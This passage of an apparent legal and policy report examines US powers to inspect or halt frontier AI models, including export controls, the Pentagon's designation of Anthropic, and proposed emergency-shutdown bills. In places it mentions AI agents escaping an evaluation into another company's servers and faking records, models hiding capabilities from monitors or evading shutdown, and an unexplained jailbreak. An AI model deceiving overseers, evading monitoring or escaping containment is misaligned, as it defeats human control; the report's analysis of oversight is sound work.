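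The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended without a decision. Legion dropped it after the government restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its own lawyers. Commerce can therefore still rely on its legal theory, which neither a court nor Congress appears to have rejected.

Legion might have lost even with the better reading of the law. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is unlawful, arbitrary or badly explained. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that Act's rules on procedure and judicial review (Justia, *Sec. 4821*, 2024). The public comment period in section 4817 still applies because the export law itself requires it.

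A company can still argue that an agency had no power to act at all, but the test is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company's challenge to export restrictions, a federal appeals court held that an ordinary legal mistake is not enough. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and specific command. The argument that using a model is not an export depends largely on BIS's own regulations and opinions, which a judge might find too ambiguous to meet that test. The ban on controlling informational materials looks more like a clear command, but it might not defeat an order that also rested on 744.22. Constitutional claims follow different rules.

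The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal the same exemption in an earlier export law. It thought courts should generally be able to review Commerce's decisions, with safeguards for foreign policy and national security. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

### What Congress asked

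On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk and whether other models on the market had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault, who could lift the order and on what criteria. They requested an answer by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published one.

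Kessler answered some of these points in July, telling members that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that assessing models was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing institute. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to tell whether these safeguards had one.

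Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, but he expected the government to write further rules on releases. Congress is considering bills that would replace this improvised method with a dedicated emergency power.

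### Other powers over developers

Export law gave the Commerce Department no authority over American users. If Anthropic had been able to verify everyone's citizenship or residency status, it could have kept both models running for citizens and permanent residents, and its American staff could have continued training new ones. Other federal and state laws cover parts of a developer's business that export controls don't, but most of them concern information or government purchases.

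| Power | Does it permit inspection? | Does it permit a halt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order of 2 June | Only with the developer's consent | No |
| Export controls | Export records, with no express right to test a model | Exports only, and access only if it counts as an export |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, for the Act's own purposes | No express power |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | Only of sales to the government and some use by its contractors |
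| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony | Yes, for unfair or deceptive practices, after a hearing, a court order or a settlement |
| California's SB 53 | No, but developers must report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but developers must report | No |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. Officials can also demand records and inspect premises to administer it. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. A president might try to block a training run by reserving the developer's computers for defence work, but this use is untested. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews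 them.

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while defence officials insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Law Commentary's *Anthropic Sues Trump Administration Over Pentagon Blacklisting of Its AI Technology*. Anthropic told the courts that the designation threatened billions of dollars in revenue. The designation did not give officials the right to inspect Anthropic's models, and the public could still use Claude.

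Anthropic challenged the designation in California and Washington because the government had relied on two procurement laws. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation under the second law. Both cases were ongoing in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

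The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from almost any company. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can question companies across an industry without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. An inquiry does not itself stop a company from using an AI system, but some FTC enforcement cases have. In 2021 the agency made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from customers' pictures. In 2023 a settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In each case the FTC alleged that the company had already misled or harmed consumers. The agency would find it harder to use that law against a model with a dangerous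 ability that nobody had yet misused, unless the developer had made false claims about its safeguards.

### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which gives officials some information about unreleased models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

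Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face intrusion did not. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked some of their records, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report that.

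The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, these developers must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

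## What would a law written for emergency shutdowns provide?

Under export law, the Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 within hours without explaining the danger, setting an end date or proving its case to anyone. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed powers designed for emergencies, but their proposals differ on what must happen before officials can use them. One bill would let officials act on a predicted disaster, another would make them wait until a system has already misbehaved, and Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a judge.

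### Four proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the U.S. House bill that would also license IVOs, has the most detailed emergency power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would start with a provisional order and could follow it with a longer final one.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917). It would require large developers to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order a developer to use those means.

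In October, Anthropic staff showed members of Congress the company's own draft bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model.

The Senate's version is the least settled. Three senators ran the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe. In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government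 should have.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | A "covered incident" outside testing | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | An unsafe model; exact test unknown |
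| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government; department unknown |
| Notice to the developer | Yes, with a chance to fix the fault, unless there is no time | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, at a hearing | No rule | Unknown | Unknown |
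| Review | Hearing at Commerce; court review after a final order | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | A judge decides before the halt | Federal court |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reaches training? | Yes | No express power | Unclear | Unknown |
| Reaches internal use? | Yes | Only for systems that customers also use | Unclear | Unknown |

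The two House bills also cover different companies. Under one, Commerce could issue an emergency order to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its revenue. The other, the Kill Switch Act, applies only if the computing for a system would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year, so it would not cover a start-up with a dangerous model but no customers.

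The bill might also exempt a new product from a large company. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means the individual model, Fable 5 would have been exempt until at least January 2027. Homeland Security could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

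### A forecast, an event or a judge

An official who acts on a forecast can prevent a disaster but has to judge something that hasn't happened. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit that judgment by requiring that the harm be foreseeable, come from a single incident and meet one of the two thresholds in the table. Rep. Trahan's office summarises the first threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, but the bill requires more than 50. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

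The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways. It could give somebody help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could therefore argue that a dangerous ability is enough, even with no sign that anyone is about to use it. A court might answer that Congress would not have used the word "imminent" if it meant such a loose test.

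The Kill Switch Act avoids forecasts. Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after deciding that one of four things had occurred outside testing:

- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
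- A system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Officials can check whether an event happened more easily than they can estimate a probability. But if the event is a mass killing, the order comes too late for the first victims. The other three kinds of incident have no minimum harm, so the bill may also allow an order too early. A coding assistant that pursued an unintended goal and deleted a few files could qualify. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which is the main protection against overreaction. The FRONTIER Act has no such express requirement for its emergency orders, although the Secretary could restrict only part of a model's use.

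Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but gives the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would supply the technical case, and the judge, who does not answer to the president, would test it before the model went offline. This gives the developer the most protection against a mistaken shutdown, but it also causes the longest delay when a shutdown is justified.

But courts can move quickly. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day it is requested, without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. If Anthropic's draft kept those rules, the delay could last only hours.

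### The June order under each text

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, he would first have had to give the company a chance to fix the jailbreak or explain in writing why there was no time. David Sacks and Anthropic gave different accounts of what happened before the order, and the written record might have settled their disagreement. Lutnick would also have had to describe the danger, the preliminary basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. If a better classifier would have removed the danger, he would have had to describe that fix.

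A provisional order could have lasted until 27 July at the latest, so the 18-day suspension would have fitted within the limit. But Anthropic might never have got a ruling. It would have had 10 days to apply for a hearing, and Commerce would then have had 30 days to decide. Even if Anthropic had applied at once, Commerce could have waited until 12 July, after the real order ended. A court could not review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on certain constitutional grounds. If Commerce lifted the provisional order first, an ordinary claim that it was unlawful would apparently never reach a judge.

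Anthropic's fastest remedy would have been to ask Lutnick to rescind the order, because he would have had to answer within 14 days. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, but the public might not have seen it, since the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions.

The jailbreak itself probably would not have met the trigger. Anthropic reported that other models could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, Commerce would have struggled to show that Fable 5 gave help that was "not publicly available". The bill has a separate exception for information that people can already find, but only from sources other than foundation models, so Anthropic could not have relied on rival models to meet it. Commerce may have had stronger evidence that it never published.

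The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could try to avoid this rule by claiming that the concern was espionage and sending a letter under export law similar to Lutnick's, which relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied in June. Researchers found the jailbreak by probing the model, and no system had resisted a shutdown or caused the damage the bill requires. Homeland Security could have argued that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the bill's exclusion for structured testing would have been a strong counterargument. Homeland Security's case would have been much stronger if criminals had then used the same technique in a real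 attack.

The bill fits the Hugging Face intrusion just as poorly. Its sponsors announced it days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). But the agents began inside an evaluation and ran mainly on a model OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The printed bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch. Lawyers could still argue that the agents had left structured testing once they reached another company's servers, but they would also have to show that the bill covered an unreleased model.

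Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to court. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and a judge would normally expect sworn statements. The Senate draft is too vague for a firm answer. Stan describes a power to block a release, but Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days.

### What defiance would cost

If Anthropic had ignored an order for all 18 days, the maximum civil penalty under the FRONTIER Act would have been $180 million per violation. The Kill Switch Act's maximum would have been $360 million. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in almost $1 billion over the same period, so it could pay either fine and still gain by ignoring the order.

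The FRONTIER Act therefore needs its other penalties. A person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, and a court would have to order compliance once the Attorney General showed a violation. An order would also bind a cloud company that knew about it and helped the developer break it. It would normally cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not fine-tune the weights and release them under a new name.

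Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would set the fine after a hearing, which raises the question of whether the Constitution requires a jury. It could also ask the Attorney General to sue. The Act has no criminal penalty of its own. The department would also have to check that the developer had obeyed, through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means.

### How regulators ground aircraft and close reactors

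The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order, with or without notice, when it believes that air safety requires immediate action. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, without killing anyone. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them by a method it approved. It approved one on 24 January, so this emergency also lasted 18 days, but the airlines knew from the start that they could fly each aircraft again once they had inspected it.

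Five years earlier, the agency had hesitated. After a second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft, but on 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day, when new evidence suggested a link between the two crashes, which had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months. Even an experienced regulator with broad power may wait too long for evidence.

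The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a licence immediately if public health or safety requires it, without waiting for an accident. In March 1987 it learned that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. Poor management was sufficient grounds because a reactor depends on alert staff. The commission did not allow a restart for about two years.

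In both industries, companies can get a hearing afterwards. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and can put the suspension on hold. The Kill Switch Act has the same two time limits, but the developer would have to petition the department that issued the order. If the department did not reply in time, the petition would fail automatically. The developer could still go to a federal appeals court.

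A nuclear operator can ask a hearing officer to lift an order's immediate effect if it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Commission staff must then show "adequate evidence". The FRONTIER Act also requires the Secretary to show "adequate evidence" at a hearing. This standard is lower than proof that a disaster is likely. That suits an emergency, but it makes the time limit more important.

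Neither regulator has to predict a minimum number of deaths. But both license equipment and operators in advance, inspect them regularly and have decades of accident data. An official overseeing AI would often have only a test result whose meaning is disputed, so copying aviation's broad wording would give that official much more discretion than the FAA has in practice.

### Are the thresholds too high or too low?

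Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that no incident the leading labs had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still order a shutdown before such damage occurred, because the bills' thresholds apply to what a model might do next. A shutdown is expensive, so for losses well below the threshold, a fine, an inspection or an order to fix the fault would usually make more sense.

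But those milder tools must exist, and the Hugging Face incident exposed a gap. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, asked for the FRONTIER Act to include new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A duty to keep agents in a secure environment would let officials deal with an escape without having to claim that it threatened 50 lives.

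The opposite worry is that the power could reach too many models, since almost any model with advanced hacking skills presents some foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar attack. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act would require a written finding and, if Commerce has published suitable methods, a technical assessment. It would also put the burden of proof on the Secretary. These safeguards are good for final orders but weaker for provisional ones, which the Secretary could issue before the finding or the assessment existed.

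### Who should hold the power, and who should write the law?

The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and could use an emergency power to punish a company the White House disliked. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's blacklist when it lost access to its own models. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but not to follow the advice. Moving the power to Homeland Security would not remove this risk, because the president chooses that department's head too.

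Requiring a judge's prior approval would deal with this problem more directly. Judges already decide technical disputes with the help of experts, and could do the same here even if they know little about AI. Commerce would have to explain its evidence clearly enough for an outsider to follow. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act alone to stop a model for a few days and require a court's approval to go further. The FRONTIER Act would never require that approval. The Secretary could follow the 45-day provisional order with a final one and keep renewing it on new findings, and a court would review it only if the developer sued.

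The judge was Anthropic's idea, and the company has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat of what happened in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also publicly argued for giving the government some power over developers. Reuters reported that in September he called for a slower pace because he feared a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. If he is right, one company's restraint would not protect anyone from the others, but a law binding every large developer might. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the government should have the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

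Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support him. Anthropic's list of dangers covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it apparently would not cover a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon. The draft would also bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, and it would override some state laws. Legislators should not reject a good clause because a company wrote it, but they should check the powers the draft would remove as carefully as those it would create.

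Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, reject Amodei's call for a slowdown but want developers to be able to turn off a system that goes rogue. Guthrie argued at an event on 8 October that China would not stop and that Congress should concentrate on immediate threats, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. This position is coherent if a dangerous system gives some warning and developers can still turn it off, but it offers less protection if neither is true.

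Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would have the government review models before their release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a covered model, extendable by another 30, and would generally have to adopt its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Such reviews would reduce the need for emergency orders but could not replace them, because testers can miss a jailbreak, as they apparently did with Fable 5.

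### The bills after the November elections

None of the four had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, was rewriting it so that states could keep stricter AI laws. The other, Republican sponsor Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues reported that she might go ahead without him. She published a summary on 19 November, but the new text had not appeared a week later.

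The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before January. If Congress doesn't, he will be in a stronger position to promote it in the new House.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. The negotiators do not appear to have introduced a bill since, and no member appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. Two of the three negotiators were Republicans, whose party will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces", could veto any of these bills. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate voted to override him, 11 Republicans would have to join them.

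## What rights does a company keep against inspectors and orders?

Congress can create new powers to inspect or stop a model, but the Constitution limits how officials may use them, and a developer can rely on those limits even if the statute doesn't mention them. The leading cases involve warehouses, junkyards, hotels and spoiled poultry, and courts have only recently begun to apply them to AI companies.

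### When inspectors need a warrant

In the 1960s Norman See refused to let a Seattle fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes, so officials need consent or a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public.

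Inspectors can get an administrative warrant without evidence that the company has broken the law. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector wanted to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that nobody had complained about. The Supreme Court required a warrant, but said he could get one by showing that a neutral inspection plan had selected the business. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise. In May 2025, however, a federal court in Texas refused to apply this lower standard to an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use*.

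The Court has also made an exception for what the Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* calls "closely" or "pervasively" regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant. Such a search must meet three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
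- The law tells owners to expect inspections, and limits their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck this down because an owner must be able to have a neutral person review the demand before facing a penalty, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains. The majority counted only four closely regulated industries in the Court's past decisions: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

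A developer has a good argument that AI isn't one of the "closely regulated" industries that officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant. In a 2021 case quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for obtaining a search warrant*, an appeals court asked whether regulation was so "comprehensive and defined" that an owner must expect periodic inspections. No American AI company could expect that today. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the June 2026 executive order on testing models expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the state laws mainly require reports.

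The government could answer that the danger matters more than the industry's age. In *Patel* the Court noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that a test based only on a long history of regulation would have excluded nuclear power. So Congress could probably bring frontier AI within the exception by passing a detailed inspection law.

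A broad exception for closely regulated businesses would let Congress reduce a company's privacy simply by regulating it more heavily, and business groups oppose it partly for this reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* calls one court's use of the exception a new threat to businesses' rights. Lower courts still have trouble deciding which businesses it covers. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent a dispute about Kansas animal inspections back to a trial judge to decide whether the business was closely regulated. No court appears to have decided whether AI developers are closely regulated, but under current law a developer would probably win on that question.

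### Acting first and hearing the company later

A warrant lets officials look for a danger. Before they stop a model, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires them to give the company notice and a chance to respond, but in an emergency they can act first. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry they considered putrid, and blocked deliveries to the warehouse when its owner refused. The Supreme Court held that a city could destroy rotten food before a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been good.

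*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer model for AI. A federal law let officials halt a surface mine at once if it created an imminent danger. The Court upheld this power partly because the law defined the danger in some detail. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine.

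For less obvious emergencies, judges use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake, how far better procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. A 90-minute deadline for switching off a model might pass this test during an attack, but not if officials had known about the flaw for weeks.

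Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to let officials cancel a model's licence before a hearing if they have evidence of an impending emergency. They also point out that a company must have a legitimate claim to whatever it is losing. A developer whose model is already on sale has a stronger claim than one that only hopes to release a model.

After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, two courts applied the *Mathews* test in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation, but Anthropic showed, without contradiction,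 that it couldn't access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A meeting or a letter beforehand could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It held that a hearing after the designation was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The court treated the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute, as evidence of urgency, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

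Both courts accepted that an emergency can justify acting first, but they disagreed about whether the government had shown one. In April the D.C. Circuit had described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither case involved a shutdown. A court could hardly call the harm contained if an order cut off every customer, though it might also give more weight to the public danger.

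If the government may act before holding a hearing, it must hold one soon enough afterward for the result to make a difference. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The state could suspend him first, but it set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide. The Court found the procedure unconstitutional because he could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision.

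The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because Commerce could take 30 days to rule on a challenge to a provisional order. The government could cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed a bank official suspended after a criminal indictment to wait up to 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already found grounds for that charge, while nobody outside the executive branch would have checked the Secretary's evidence. Damages are also a less reliable remedy than in the Chicago poultry case, because federal law usually bars claims over officials' discretionary decisions. As a precaution, Congress could require a hearing within days, access to the unclassified evidence, and a decision by someone who did not issue the order.

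### Trade secrets and compensation

Even when the procedure is fair, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to federal officials using and disclosing its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the company's rights depended on what it could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Disclosure could be a taking if the law at the time promised secrecy, but not if the law warned that officials might disclose the data, because a company that then submitted it in return for permission to sell had accepted those terms.

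A developer would have its best takings claim over a model it trained before Congress passed an inspection law, especially if officials published the weights or gave them to a rival. The government would reply that a confidential inspection preserves the trade secret, and that the law gives companies fair warning about models they train later. If the developer won, it would normally get money rather than an order stopping the inspection.

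xAI used part of this argument to challenge AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge did not rule out that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its secrets too general, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer defending its weights would not have that problem, because the weights are a specific file that it keeps secret.

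xAI has a better point about timing, since the law also covers systems released before it passed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* considers this worth watching, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty. xAI appealed, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

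A developer might also argue that having to give an evaluator a permanent desk in its office amounts to a taking of its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said that reasonable searches are not takings, and neither are inspections required in return for a licence, if they are related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. A licensing law would therefore give evaluators a firmer right to stay than an order that simply required the developer to admit them.

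A developer would struggle to get compensation for a short pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. Judges look at the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A developer would have a much stronger claim if the government permanently banned a safe model, but the government could reply that nobody has a property right to endanger the public.

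### Is a model speech?

Under the First Amendment, a company could get an order cancelled for violating free speech, rather than only receive money. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write, but not a model's weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a mathematician challenged the licensing of encryption software. An appeals court protected code that people can read, but did not extend that protection to code meant only for machines. It later withdrew its opinion, which is therefore not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does.

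A developer would do better to argue from its users' rights. People use models to write and to find information, so an order that shuts one down stops them from using it for either. The government could answer that it is targeting the model's ability to attack computers, not anyone's opinions. That answer would be more convincing if the order blocked only hacking requests. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are speech.

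If model releases are protected speech, officials who must approve each one start to resemble censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. Mark and Scher think an approval system for models could meet similar requirements. They are more doubtful about banning the publication of AI research, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

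Courts usually apply a milder free-speech test to laws that force a company to disclose facts. In the xAI case, the judge treated AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech, and xAI came closer to winning on this point than on its trade-secret claim, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law because developers control nearly all the information about how they build their models. A requirement to report confidentially to an inspector should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish, though it does less for the public.

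A company may have a simpler claim if officials punished it for criticising them. The rule against such retaliation is well settled, but it is hard to prove why an official acted. The two Anthropic rulings also disagree about retaliation. The California judge found unlawful retaliation, noting that the Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat while still trying to make a deal with it. The D.C. Circuit attributed the ban to the failed contract talks and found no causal link to Anthropic's public advocacy.

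### When a fine requires a jury

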